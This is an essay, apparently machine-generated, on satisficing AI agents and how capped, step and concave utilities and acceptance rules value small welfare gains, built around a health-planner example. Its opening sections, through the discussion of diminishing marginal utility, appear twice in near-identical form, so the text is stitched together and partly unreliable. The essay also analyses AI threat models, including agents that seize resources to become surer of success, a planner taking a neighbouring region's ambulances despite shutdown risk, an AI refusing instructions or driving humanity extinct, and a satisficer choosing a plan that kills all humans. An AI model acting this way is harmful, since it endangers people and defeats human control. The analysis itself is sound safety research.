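# Satisficing AI Agents and Small Welfare Gains Beyond the Aspiration Level

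## What a small gain is worth to an agent that serves total welfare

An agent satisfices when it settles for an option that is good enough instead of holding out for the best one. The level that counts as good enough is the agent's aspiration. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide. Moral philosophers and AI researchers have since borrowed it, sometimes for agents that act for the good of others. For these agents, an aspiration raises the question of what to do about a chance to do slightly more good once they have done enough.

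Suppose an AI system plans a regional health service, including where clinics open and which vaccines each district gets. Let W be the number of healthy life-years the system secures in a year, where a healthy life-year is one year of one person's life in good health. The system's aspiration level, A, is 1,000. The small gain is one more healthy life-year, which the system might get by changing a vaccination van's Thursday route.

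The system has an impersonal aggregate objective, which adds up the welfare of everyone concerned. It gives no extra weight to the system itself or to welfare that the system, rather than somebody else, brings about. If a charity would run the van anyway, sending it adds nothing to W, and the objective gives no value to getting the credit. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses such cases through Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who can take a job in weapons research that another scientist will take if he refuses. Act-consequentialists hold that an action's moral status derives entirely from the difference it makes to outcomes. George's choice makes none because another scientist would replace him, so his contribution is worth zero, whatever its size. The small gain in the health example, by contrast, is a life-year that nobody would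 otherwise have.

### The linear maximizer

Health plans have uncertain results, so the system needs a way to compare gambles. The usual one is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the products. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), lists this among the classical rules of rational choice. For a plan a with possible outcomes s,

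expected value of a = Σ P(s, given a) × V(s),

and the rule is to pick the plan for which this sum is largest. A linear maximizer is an agent that follows the rule with V equal to total welfare, so that each unit of welfare counts the same.

Now take two plans that differ only in that one of them yields an extra amount g. The difference in their expected value is

E[W + g] − E[W] = E[g].

To a linear maximizer, the value of a gain does not depend on the existing total, W. Going from 1,000 life-years to 1,001 is worth exactly one, and so is going from ten billion to ten billion and one, although the extra year adds a tenth of a percent in the first case and a hundred-millionth of a percent in the second. A 1-in-1,000 chance of gaining 1,000 life-years is also worth one, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the maximizer is indifferent between that chance and one certain life-year.

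This does not mean that the agent will always secure the extra year. If the van could gain two life-years on another route, it goes there. The small gain can lose to a bigger rival for the same resources, but the total already in hand is not a rival and takes nothing away from it. (The total does have to be finite. Adding one to an infinite sum leaves the sum as it was, and Venkatesh notes that expected-value reasoning about small contributions fails in cases with infinities.)

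Economists commonly assume that money is worth less to a person the more of it he has, but I think this is a weak, or at least incomplete, analogy for the value of life-years. A rich man's extra dollar goes to somebody who already has plenty, while an extra life-year may well go to somebody who has had none of the others. One could still value the total on a curve instead of linearly. On a logarithmic scale, for instance, one more life-year is worth about 0.001 when the total is 1,000 and about a ten-billionth when the total is ten billion. But a defender of the curve would have to explain why the good fortune of strangers makes this person's year count for less.

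## What a small gain is worth to an agent that serves total welfare

A satisficing agent settles for an option that is good enough instead of holding out for the best one. The level that counts as good enough is called its aspiration level. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide, and moral philosophers and AI researchers have since adopted it, sometimes for agents that act for the good of others. This raises the question of what such an agent does when it has already done enough good but could do slightly more.

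Suppose an AI system plans a regional health service, deciding where clinics open, how ambulances rotate and which district gets which vaccines. Let W be the number of healthy life-years the system secures in a year, where a healthy life-year is one year of one person's life in good health. The system's aspiration, A, is 1,000. The small gain is one more healthy life-year, which the system might get by rerouting a vaccination van on Thursdays.

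The system's goal is an impersonal aggregate objective, meaning that it adds up the welfare of everyone concerned and gives no special weight to the system itself or to who brings the welfare about. If a charity would run the van anyway, sending it adds nothing to W, and the system doesn't value the credit. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses such cases through a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a chemist named George can take a job in weapons research that another scientist will take if he refuses. Act-consequentialists hold that the moral status of an action derives entirely from the difference it makes to outcomes, and George's choice makes none. On their view, his contribution is worth zero, whatever its size, because someone else would replace it. The small gain in the health example does add to W, because it is a life-year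 that nobody would otherwise have.

### The linear maximizer

Health plans have uncertain results, so the system needs a way to compare gambles. The usual one is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the products. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), lists this among the classical rules of rational choice. For a plan a with possible outcomes s,

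expected value of a = Σ P(s, given a) × V(s),

and the rule is to pick the plan for which this sum is largest. A linear maximizer is an agent that follows the rule with V equal to total welfare, so that each unit of welfare counts the same.

Now take two plans that differ only in that one of them yields an extra amount g. The difference in their expected value is

E[W + g] − E[W] = E[g].

For a linear maximizer, the value of a gain doesn't depend on the existing total, W. An extra life-year is worth exactly one whether the total is 1,000 or ten billion, although it raises the total by a tenth of a percent in the first case and a hundred-millionth of a percent in the second. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 life-years is also worth one, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so a linear maximizer is indifferent between that chance and one certain life-year.

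It doesn't follow that the agent will always secure the extra year. If the van could gain two life-years on another route, it goes there. The small gain can lose to a bigger rival for the same resources, but the total already in hand is not a rival and takes nothing away from it. (The total does have to be finite. Adding one to an infinite sum leaves the sum as it was, and Venkatesh notes that the appeal to expected difference fails in cases involving infinities.)

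The diminishing value of money is a weak reason to think that each additional life-year is worth less than the one before. Economists commonly assume that money is worth less to a person the more of it he has. A rich man's extra dollar goes to someone who already has plenty, but the thousand-and-first life-year may well go to someone who got none of the first thousand. An agent could still value total life-years on a logarithmic scale, where one more is worth about 0.001 when the total is 1,000 and about a ten-billionth when the total is ten billion. But a defender of that scale needs to explain why the good fortune of strangers makes this person's year count for less.

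### "Too small to matter"

The complaint that one's own contribution is too small to matter is part of the free rider problem, in which people enjoy a shared good and leave the work of providing it to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people have recognized the problem in specific contexts for millennia, arguably since Glaucon's speech in Plato.

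In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explains why large groups so often fail to act in their common interest. One of his examples is a stockholder in a badly managed corporation with thousands of owners. Any effort she makes to oust the managers will probably fail, and if it succeeds, most of the higher dividends will go to the other owners. So neither she nor any other stockholder has an incentive to try.

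Two things discourage the stockholder, and the health example lets us consider them separately. One is her tiny share of the benefit. Suppose a resident of a region of a million people could give up an evening to gain the region one life-year, spread evenly over everyone. Her own share would be about 32 seconds, and if she counts only that, she won't give up the evening. An agent with an impersonal aggregate objective counts all million shares, which add up to a year, and that is worth an evening. Olson's result holds for members who pursue their individual interests, so it gives the health planner no reason to slack.

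The stockholder is also discouraged because her effort will probably change nothing. Venkatesh collects several faulty arguments for this kind of discouragement, including that a problem is very big and one's own impact on it comparatively small. He replies that "Small effects are still effects," and that an effect can look small just because the problem is huge. Helping one child get an education barely reduces global poverty, but it may transform the child's life. Low odds don't make an act negligible either, since act-consequentialists condemn firing a gun at someone when only one of several chambers is loaded, even though the shot will probably do no harm. Philosopher Richard Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) uses the name "Rounding to Zero Fallacy" for treating a tiny chance as no chance at all, a mistake that a linear maximizer avoids if it multiplies correctly.

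Not everybody accepts that small acts always carry an expected benefit. The philosopher Julia Nefsky, drawing on Derek Parfit's cases of tiny contributions, argues that some individual acts are too small to push any outcome over a threshold. Mark Budolfson points out that we are often fairly sure an act will not trigger one. Venkatesh reports both doubts but does not settle the dispute. These are serious doubts about whether, say, one more box of gloves in a hospital storeroom improves anyone's health even in expectation, but they don't change how a linear maximizer values an expected gain. If E[g] is zero, it values the gloves at zero, and if E[g] is one life-year, it values them at one life-year.

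### What Simon's aspiration level was for

Simon was addressing a different problem, which he traced in his 1978 Nobel lecture to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The two agencies that jointly ran the playgrounds appeared to agree on their objectives, but they constantly quarrelled over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. Simon's economics books suggested that the managers should balance the return on the last dollar in each use. He concluded that they didn't because they had no way to work out those returns, since nobody had a measurable relation between spending and results.

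In his 1955 paper, Simon extends this into a general criticism of "economic man". Classical rationality requires an agent to assign a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently, and know either what will happen or how probable each outcome is. He saw no evidence that people do, or can do, these computations in situations of any complexity. His replacement divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at what psychologists called the aspiration level. The agent searches for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and stops when it finds one. This can take far less computation. In two chess positions that Simon worked through, the next sixteen moves might be expected to allow about 10^24 legal variations, but a search for a clearly won position needed to examine fewer than 100.

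Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a second paper in 1956. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), he wrote that the satisficer accepts good-enough options "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". He also recalled his first attempts to influence large affairs in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, and remarked that there "a result even of size epsilon could be important", where epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

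In Simon's account, aspiration levels also rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A health planner that worked this way would raise A above 1,000 in an easy year, and the extra life-year would count again. The planner in the running example has a fixed A, which is simpler but gives the extra life-year no weight.

If the aspiration level A is fixed at 1,000 life-years, the value of another life-year can depend on the current total. At 990, it brings the system closer to A, but at 1,000 it may count for nothing, even if the person who would gain it is in the same need. The old complaint therefore seems to apply again to an agent whose objective was supposed to exclude it.

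The resemblance is only partial, though. The old complaint is that the contribution is tiny beside the whole, whereas a satisficing system disregards a gain because it lies above the aspiration level. This indifference is easiest to overlook when the gain is small, but a system that ignores the 1,001st life-year may also ignore the next 500 all at once. Nobody would call 500 life-years too small to matter in a region that secures 1,000.

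### Not looking, not caring, and cancelling

It also matters what "counts for nothing" means in practice, because at least three kinds of behaviour go by that description.

An agent may stop looking once it reaches its target. The planner reaches 1,000, stops searching through van routes, and never learns that the Thursday change exists. Simon mostly describes this behaviour. He compares it to linear programming, a method for planning under constraints. If a plan only has to reach a given pay-off, there is no need to check whether another plan would do better once one reaches it. Such an agent may still prefer more to less, in which case it takes a nurse's suggestion of the better route if the change has no drawbacks.

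An agent may instead be indifferent to a gain it knows about. When the nurse points out the route, the planner registers that W would be 1,001, but this gives it no reason to switch or to refuse. Its choice then depends on something other than welfare, such as which plan comes first in a list.

Finally, an agent may act to cancel the gain. For example, the nurse has already changed the route, the forecast is 1,001, and the planner intervenes to bring it back to 1,000. The agent would have to treat the surplus as an error to do this, because an agent that is merely indifferent to the surplus has no motive to remove it.

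Simon's example of a house sale shows how easily the first two are confused. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon anticipates the objection that a rational person would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are very satisfactory. One of his answers is that offers may arrive one after another, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another is that the two-way division may be a fair approximation to a finer scale on which extra money matters less and less. Both answers defend the simple scale as a convenience, and neither implies that the seller is indifferent to the extra $9,000. In the paper's appendix, when several offers above the acceptance price come in on the same day, the seller takes the highest, so he still prefers more money even when he has stopped looking. But a machine that took the two-valued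 scale literally, as its whole goal, would be indifferent between $16,000 and $25,000.

Simon's 1953 draft of the paper, written at the RAND Corporation, sets out several versions of the rule, which differ in what must reach the aspiration level: every possible outcome, the expected value, or all but a small probability of the outcomes. A plan with an even chance of 900 or 1,100 life-years has an expected value of 1,000, so it meets the health planner's aspiration under the expected-value version but fails the version that requires every outcome to reach 1,000. Whether a plan meets the aspiration is therefore ambiguous until the designer specifies which quantity must reach 1,000.

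All three kinds of agent can produce a plan worth 1,000 life-years and stop there, so observing the planner's ordinary work will not show which kind it is. A tester would have to offer it an improvement that is already worked out and takes no effort or resources to adopt, and see whether it reliably accepts. If it does not, the next test is to let the improvement happen by default and see whether the planner works to undo it.

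## Utility that stops rising at the aspiration

One way to give an aspiration to an agent that maximizes expected value is to change what it values but keep its decision rule. The health planner still picks the plan with the highest expected value, but the value it puts on an outcome, its utility, stops rising once W reaches 1,000.

Utility that stops rising at the aspiration can take two forms. Capped utility is min(W, A), the smaller of welfare W and the aspiration A. If the aspiration is 1,000 life-years, a year with 990 life-years has a capped utility of 990, while years with 1,000 and 1,500 both have a capped utility of 1,000. Step utility is 1 if W reaches A and 0 otherwise, so a year with 999 life-years is as bad as a year with none. Simon's two-valued scale, taken literally, is a step utility.

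Step utility may look too crude for anyone to use, but it is common in work on AI. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the example is an agent with a utility of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines an optimal agent as one that maximizes the probability of achieving its goal, which amounts to the same thing. Something similar happens when developers train a model by rewarding it with 1 for solving a task and 0 for failing. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that with only two possible rewards the best policy is to maximize the probability of the higher one. (It adds that most such training also includes adjustments, such as penalties for long answers, that create more than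 two possible totals.)

### What one more life-year adds

If the planner knew exactly how the year would turn out, an extra life-year under a cap would count fully at 990 and not at all at 1,000. But a plan with a forecast of 1,000 might deliver 970 or 1,030, so the planner has to average over the possible outcomes.

Let g be the small gain, and suppose that it arrives however the year goes. Under capped utility, the gain adds its full size if W would otherwise fall short of A by at least g, and it adds nothing if W would reach A anyway. If W would fall short by less than g, the gain adds only what is missing, but for a small gain this is too rare to matter much. So

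expected increase in capped utility ≈ g × P(W < A).

Under step utility, the gain makes a difference only if it carries W across the line. For that, W must otherwise land in the narrow strip between A − g and A. The probability of landing there is roughly the width of the strip times the probability density of W at A, written f(A), which is the height of the forecast's probability curve at that point. So

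expected increase in step utility ≈ g × f(A).

Suppose that W follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20, so that W falls within 20 life-years of the forecast in about two years out of three. One extra life-year then adds approximately the following:

| Forecast (mean of W) | Added to capped utility | Added to step utility |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | nearly 1 | 0.00000007 |
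| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,040 | 0.023 | 0.0027 |
| 1,100 | 0.0000003 | 0.00000007 |

The capped column is in life-years and the step column is in probability of success, so comparing 0.5 with 0.02 is meaningless. The useful comparison is between values in the same column.

Under the cap, the planner's motive to add a life-year weakens as it grows more confident of reaching the aspiration. At a forecast of 900, the year will almost certainly fall short, so an extra life-year is worth nearly as much as it is to a linear maximizer. At 1,000, the chance of falling short is even, so the life-year is worth half as much as it is to the maximizer. At 1,100, five standard deviations above the aspiration, it is worth about 3 ten-millionths as much.

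With step utility, a planner's motive to add a life-year is strongest when it expects to land at the aspiration, and weakens on both sides. One more life-year does as little for a planner that expects to miss the aspiration by 100 as for one that expects to exceed it by 100. The planner at 900 would still value a large improvement that took it to 1,000, but a single life-year almost certainly leaves it short, and step utility doesn't reward a smaller shortfall.

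How much the value fades depends on the margin relative to the uncertainty. If the standard deviation were 50 instead of 20, the capped planner at 1,100 would value the extra life-year at 0.023 again. So if a planner's forecasts improve and nothing else changes, it can give far less weight to the same person's extra year.

How much the capped planner values a gain also depends on when the gain arrives. The Thursday van route yields one life-year every year, while an emergency vaccine stock yields one only in years that would otherwise fall short of the target. At a forecast of 1,040, about 2.3% of years would fall short, so the stock yields an expected 0.023 life-years per year, against one for the van. The capped planner values the two about equally, because the van's life-year adds to its utility only in those same years.

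An insurer with capped utility will give something up to reduce uncertainty. At a forecast of 1,000, halving the standard deviation from 20 to 10 raises expected utility by about 4, roughly as much as adding ten life-years to the forecast would. Step utility can instead give a planner a reason to take more risk when its forecast is below the aspiration. With a forecast of 980 and a standard deviation of 20, the planner has a 16% chance of reaching 1,000. Switching to a plan with the same forecast and a standard deviation of 40 raises that chance to 31%.

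The step planner can take dreadful gambles. Given a choice between a certain 999 life-years and a 1% chance of 1,000 with none otherwise, it takes the 1% chance, giving up 989 expected life-years for a small chance of gaining one. A capped planner would never do this because it counts every life-year below the aspiration in full. For a goal like regional health, that seems a decisive reason to prefer the cap.

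### Why the agent is still a maximizer

A utility function with a flat top makes every outcome on the flat part equally good, but it contains no rule for when to stop, so the agent still looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that settles for a set amount of utility as a maximizer whose utility has an upper limit. A commenter there shows how to convert a threshold u on any utility U into such a function, by defining a new utility V that is 1 when U is above u and 0 otherwise. An agent that only wants to get above the threshold is then an ordinary maximizer of expected V.

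Nate Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, writes out the procedure for an enchanted broom whose job is to fill a cauldron. The broom calculates the expected utility of each available action, then outputs more or less the action with the highest result. The procedure has no step for checking whether a result is good enough.

In a standard AI safety example, a powerful system has to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car is worth nothing in itself. The system may keep acting after it paints the car because it cannot be completely sure that it has succeeded. The paint might peel, or a camera might be faulty. It therefore ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with a probability of 0.999, and a plan with 0.99999 above both.

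Utility is capped at 1 here, but expected utility can keep rising towards 1 without reaching it. Suppose that for every plan there is another that uses slightly more energy and is slightly more likely to succeed. Then no plan that leaves energy unused can be the best one. The system might convert all the matter it could reach into pink cars if that made it slightly more likely that at least one of them was pink.

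*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his example of an agent that wants to make ten paperclips and has apparently made them. The agent always gets more value from becoming surer that there are ten than from doing nothing. Armstrong likewise describes an agent with bounded utility as obsessively counting the paperclips it already has.

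The health planner is in the same position at a forecast of 1,100. Its chance of missing the aspiration is about 3 in 10 million, and sending a spare van would lower that chance. If the van has no other use and the planner's utility contains nothing but capped welfare, the planner sends it. It accepts the nurse's free improvement to the Thursday route for the same reason, which is very weak but has nothing to outweigh it. The planner gives no value to life-years above the aspiration, so the surplus life-year is a by-product of its caution.

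The two routes tie only if the planner is certain of reaching 1,000 on either one, and then a tie-breaker decides between them. A real computer might treat them as tied before the planner is certain, by rounding a tiny difference down to zero, but that rounding error would have little to do with what anyone considers good enough.

An agent with a flat-topped utility will not necessarily use up everything it can reach. The argument that it will assumes that extra effort keeps raising the probability of success, but drastic effort may lower it. If the planner seized a neighbouring region's ambulances, people might shut it down, and that risk could easily be larger than 3 in 10 million. The risk of being shut down gives some protection against a weak system, but less against one strong enough to overcome the resistance.

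A deadline also helps, because W counts the life-years secured in one year and no later effort can change it. Rechecking the count is useful only while the planner could still make up a shortfall. A goal with no end date, such as ensuring that ten paperclips exist, leaves that possibility open indefinitely. However, a deadline doesn't limit how hard the planner tries before it passes.

The planner would also stop if its utility included a penalty for using resources, since almost any penalty outweighs 3 ten-millionths of a life-year. But the penalty would be the reason it stopped, because flat utility above the aspiration makes the value of extra effort very small without making it negative.

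All of this depends on applying the cap to each outcome before averaging. Another commenter on Armstrong's post contrasts this with capping the average. In the commenter's example, the aspiration is nine paperclips and a gamble gives the agent a 1-in-10^100 chance of making 10^101. The expected number is ten, so an agent that caps the average is fully satisfied with the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent that caps each outcome values the gamble at practically zero and makes nine paperclips instead.

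The difference would matter in a health service with an aspiration of 1,000 life-years. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of gaining ten billion life-years, and otherwise none, has an expected total of 10,000, ten times the aspiration, but its expected capped utility is only 0.001. Capping the average is close to using an acceptance rule, which permits any plan with expected welfare of at least A. Such a rule does not drive the agent to pursue certainty, but it permits long shots that an agent maximizing expected capped utility would reject.

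### What the agent gives up for certainty

The pursuit of certainty can cost a great deal of welfare. Suppose the planner can either follow its existing plan, which yields exactly 1,000 life-years for sure, or start a new vaccination programme. The programme has a 99.9% chance of yielding 10,000 life-years and a 0.1% chance of yielding 900. Its expected total is

0.999 × 10,000 + 0.001 × 900 = 9,990.9,

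and a linear maximizer starts it at once. The capped planner counts the 10,000 as 1,000, so for this planner the programme is worth

0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 900 = 999.9.

The planner keeps the existing plan, which is worth 1,000, and gives up about 8,990 expected life-years to avoid an expected shortfall of 0.1. A step planner makes the same choice, because a 99.9% chance of success is lower than 100%.

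Some caution about gambles with welfare is reasonable. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew writes that most people will think someone who values each extra quality-adjusted life-year equally may still prefer 30 of them for sure to a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of none. That choice gives up 20 of an expected 50 to avoid a 50% chance of getting nothing. Few people who sympathize with it would defend the capped planner's choice to give up about 90% of the expected total to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling 10% short.

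A larger payoff from the programme would not change the capped planner's choice. If success brought ten billion life-years instead of 10,000, the planner would still value the programme at 999.9. Raising the chance of success to 99.9999% would not be enough either, since the existing plan is certain.

Because the capped planner puts no value on life-years above the aspiration, it passes over small gains there. It will also give up any number of those life-years to reduce the risk of a shortfall even slightly.

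### Replacing the flat part with a slope

A designer who dislikes this exchange can use a concave utility, which keeps rising but does so more and more slowly. One example is

u(W) = 1 − exp(−W/500).

Utility is 0 when W is 0 and rises towards 1 without reaching it. The slope of the curve is the value of one more life-year. As a fraction of its value at W = 0, this slope is exp(−W/500), which at W = 1,000 is exp(−2), or 13.5%.

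The value of a small gain falls gradually through 1,000, dropping by about a third from 16.5% at 900 to 11% at 1,100. Under the cap, it falls from nearly 1 to 3 ten-millionths over the same range. The planner's confidence also no longer matters much. With a forecast of 1,000, a standard deviation of 20 raises the value of the extra life-year by less than 0.1% compared with no uncertainty.

The planner with this curve now prefers the vaccination programme, which has an expected utility of 0.9998, to the sure 1,000, which has a utility of 0.865. This planner would start the programme at any chance of success above about 18%. A linear maximizer would need only 1.1%, and no chance short of certainty is enough for the capped planner.

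Forethought recommends this family of curves for AI systems, though it applies them to resources such as money and computing power, so that misaligned systems will prefer a modest payment to a risky takeover. The general form is 1 − exp(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how cautious the system is. With wealth in dollars and α at 0.01, a system would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The curve has a ceiling, so no prize is large enough to make up for a sufficiently big drop in the odds. The health planner's curve also has a ceiling, so the planner prefers a sure 1,000 life-years to an 86% chance of any number of life-years and a 14% chance of none.

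Differences in utility describe how an agent chooses between gambles. If going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $1,000 to $1,001, the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. This preference doesn't determine how hard the agent will work for a dollar at either level. As Forethought warns, "Diminishing marginal utility doesn't imply diminishing marginal motivation." The 13.5% therefore doesn't imply that the planner would make only 13.5% of the effort for an extra life-year at 1,000.

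When the results of each plan are certain, the planner with the concave utility always picks the plan with more life-years, as a linear maximizer does. The curve matters when one plan helps more in good years and another helps more in bad years. It would also matter if the designer subtracted a penalty for effort on the same scale, because a fixed penalty would outweigh small gains more easily as W rose.

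For this reason, a slope does not solve the pink-car problem. A reader argues in a comment on Forethought's newsletter that AI systems need diminishing marginal utility to keep them from finishing a task and then using up the world's resources to be "really really really sure" of it. But a concave utility still gives every bit of extra certainty some value. It also gives the surplus value for its own sake, so the health planner has one more reason to carry on.

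The planner also no longer has an aspiration level. The number 1,000 does not appear in the formula, and no total counts as enough, so the planner will keep pursuing apparent gains even where they come from errors in the welfare measure. The curve discounts gains at every level, including levels below what the designers considered adequate. A life-year at 900 counts nearly in full under the cap but at 16.5% here.

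The same curve magnifies losses. In the running example W cannot fall below zero, where a life-year counts about 7.4 times as much as at 1,000, which may be acceptable. But some measures of welfare count severe suffering as negative, and at a total of −5,000 one unit would count about 22,000 times as much as at zero. Under the cap, it would count the same as any other unit below the aspiration.

Forethought considers what an AI system with this kind of utility over human welfare might do if given an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. The system might refuse, even if people judged the risk well worth taking. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out fates worse than extinction. Forethought therefore advises AI companies against combining this type of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization. The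 advice applies directly to a planner whose only goal is a concave function of total welfare, at least where the total can become very negative.

A more modest repair keeps the cap's treatment of everything below 1,000 but lets utility rise slowly above that level. If each life-year above the aspiration counts as 0.01 of a life-year below it, the vaccination programme is worth about 1,090, against 1,000 for the sure plan, and the planner starts it. The planner would do the same at any weight above about one ninety-thousandth.

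However, this repair removes the ceiling on utility, which protected against long shots. If each surplus life-year counts as 0.01, a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than 100 billion life-years, and otherwise none, beats a certain 1,000.

If utility has a ceiling but never stops rising, small gains must eventually add almost no utility, because a limited amount of utility is spread over an unlimited number of possible life-years. On the curve above, one more life-year at a total of 10,000 adds about two-billionths as much utility as it does at zero. Replacing 500 with 5,000 in the formula raises that figure to 13.5%, and raises the figure at 1,000 to 82%. But it also makes the planner much more willing to take risks. The planner would now give up a sure 1,000 life-years for a 19% chance of a large enough prize and otherwise nothing, whereas under the original curve it would need a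 chance of more than 86%.

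## Rules that accept any option that is good enough

A designer can also change the planner's decision rule without changing how it values life-years. An acceptance rule permits any plan whose expected welfare is at least A and doesn't rank the plans it permits. If A is 1,000, the rule doesn't favor a plan with an expected welfare of 1,300 over one with 1,000.

The acceptance rule treats the small gain differently from a capped utility. At a forecast of 1,000, the capped planner valued one more life-year at 0.5. Under the acceptance rule, that life-year is worth nothing, because the plan already passes and uncertainty around the forecast doesn't affect the test. At a forecast of 999, the same life-year determines whether the planner may adopt the plan.

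### Capping the average

Armstrong's definition in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* is of this kind. His agent wants an expected nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having built ten. Written for life-years, this kind of goal is the first of these two formulas, and the capped planner's goal is the second:

min(E[W], A) and E[min(W, A)].

A rule can average an option's welfare across outcomes and then compare the average with the aspiration level, or it can apply the level to each outcome before averaging. The first kind of rule accepts long shots that the second rejects, because a huge surplus in one outcome can make up for having nothing in all the others.

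A reader of the post imagined Armstrong's agent choosing between 20 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none, and expected it to take the certain 20. According to a reply, the agent is indifferent because both options have an expected total above nine, so it "will need some sort of tie-breaker". The reader objected that only the certain option guarantees that the agent stays satisfied. The reply was that the agent has no motive to stay satisfied, only to take an option that meets the threshold now.

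One could also require that the expected total never fall below the threshold later. An objection in the same exchange is that the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, because an expectation doesn't change if no new information arrives. The health planner could similarly adopt a plan with a forecast of 1,000 and then stop reading reports from the clinics.

### Choosing among the acceptable plans

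Suppose the planner has three plans that cost the same and will certainly yield 1,000, 1,001 and 1,300 life-years. The acceptance rule permits all three, so whether anybody gets the extra life-year depends on the tie-breaker, the rule that selects one of the permitted plans. Maximizers need tie-breakers too, but they seldom face exactly equal options, whereas an agent with an acceptance rule usually has ties to break.

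A comment on Armstrong's later post *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) defines a satisficer more fully, by a function that scores options, a threshold, and an order in which the agent considers the options. The agent chooses the first option that reaches the threshold, so these three parts determine its choice exactly. An aspiration of 1,000 life-years sets the threshold but not the order in which the agent considers options.

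| Tie-breaker | Choice among the three plans | Does the planner secure at least 1,001? |
|---|---|---|
| First found | Whichever comes up first | Only if a better plan comes up before the 1,000 plan |
| Random | Each with a chance of one in three | Two times in three |
| Least effort | Still tied, if effort is the same | Only if a better plan takes less effort |
| Least side effect | The plan that disturbs least | Only if a better plan disturbs less |
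| Most welfare | 1,300 | Always |

Under the first-found rule, the region gets the extra life-year only if a nurse suggests the new van route before the planner reaches the 1,000 plan. The rule can also lead to outcomes much worse than a forgone life-year. Another commenter on the 2015 post imagines a satisficer that finds a plan to make ten paperclips and kill all humans before it finds a plan just to make ten paperclips. Both plans are good enough, so it chooses the first.

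The odds of a good outcome under random choice depend on how the planner counts its plans, even though random choice looks fairer. With three plans, two of which give at least 1,001 life-years, the chance of getting at least that many is two in three. If the planner lists ten versions of the plan that gives 1,000 life-years, differing only in the colour of the van, the chance drops to two in twelve.

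The least-effort rule leaves the three plans tied if they take the same effort. Otherwise it picks the one that takes the least, however small the difference. The planner turns down the life-year if the new Thursday route is a kilometre longer and takes it if the route is a kilometre shorter. Because the rule doesn't weigh effort against welfare above the aspiration level, the planner would also give up 300 life-years to save the kilometre.

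Choosing the acceptable option with the least side effect is closer to what many people want from a satisficer. The commenter who gave the fuller specification calls a satisficer "well-behaved" if it considers options in ascending order of effort and harm to others. If asked to adjust the light in a room, such an agent would try the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. The commenter notes that this amounts to solving a second optimization problem, minimizing effort and harm subject to reaching the threshold, and suggests a looser ordering to keep the computation simple.

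Whether this tie-breaker favours the extra life-year depends on what counts as a side effect. Someone who lives another year in good health will travel, spend money and perhaps vote. A measure that treated every change in the world as a disturbance would count all of that against the plan.

Armstrong's post says that a limited satisficer should not make large changes to the world for low gains, should give little effective help to an agent that maximizes the same goal, and should put up little effective resistance to one that minimizes it. A health planner that met the second requirement would be of little use to a charity trying to secure as many life-years as possible. A reader doubted that a satisficer could meet the third requirement, since an agent with a threshold would use everything it had against anyone who made the threshold hard to reach. Armstrong answered that he wanted to avoid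 this behaviour, and that his threshold was meant to vary with how hard the goal was to achieve.

### Breaking ties by welfare

The last tie-breaker in the table recovers the lost life-year by choosing the acceptable plan with the most expected welfare. But it also turns the planner back into a linear maximizer whenever at least one plan is acceptable.

The proof is short. Let m be a plan with the highest expected welfare of all the plans available, and suppose that at least one plan, g, is acceptable. Then

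E[W given m] ≥ E[W given g] ≥ A,

so m is acceptable too. No acceptable plan can beat m, because no plan of any kind can. The best acceptable plans are therefore exactly the best plans overall, and the planner chooses as a linear maximizer would.

The aspiration level A has no effect on the choice, because the planner picks 1,300 whether A is 10, 1,000 or 1,299. A satisficer that always takes free gains this way is no longer satisficing, even if its code still includes an aspiration level.

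The proof assumes that a best plan exists. Tucker's *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)* discusses cases where none does, such as a genie who will grant whatever level of welfare one names. Because a better option always exists in such cases, neither a linear maximizer nor the most-welfare tie-breaker can pick one. An agent with a plain acceptance rule can simply name a level that is high enough. The planner is unlikely to need this advantage, since a regional health service serves a finite number of people over one year.

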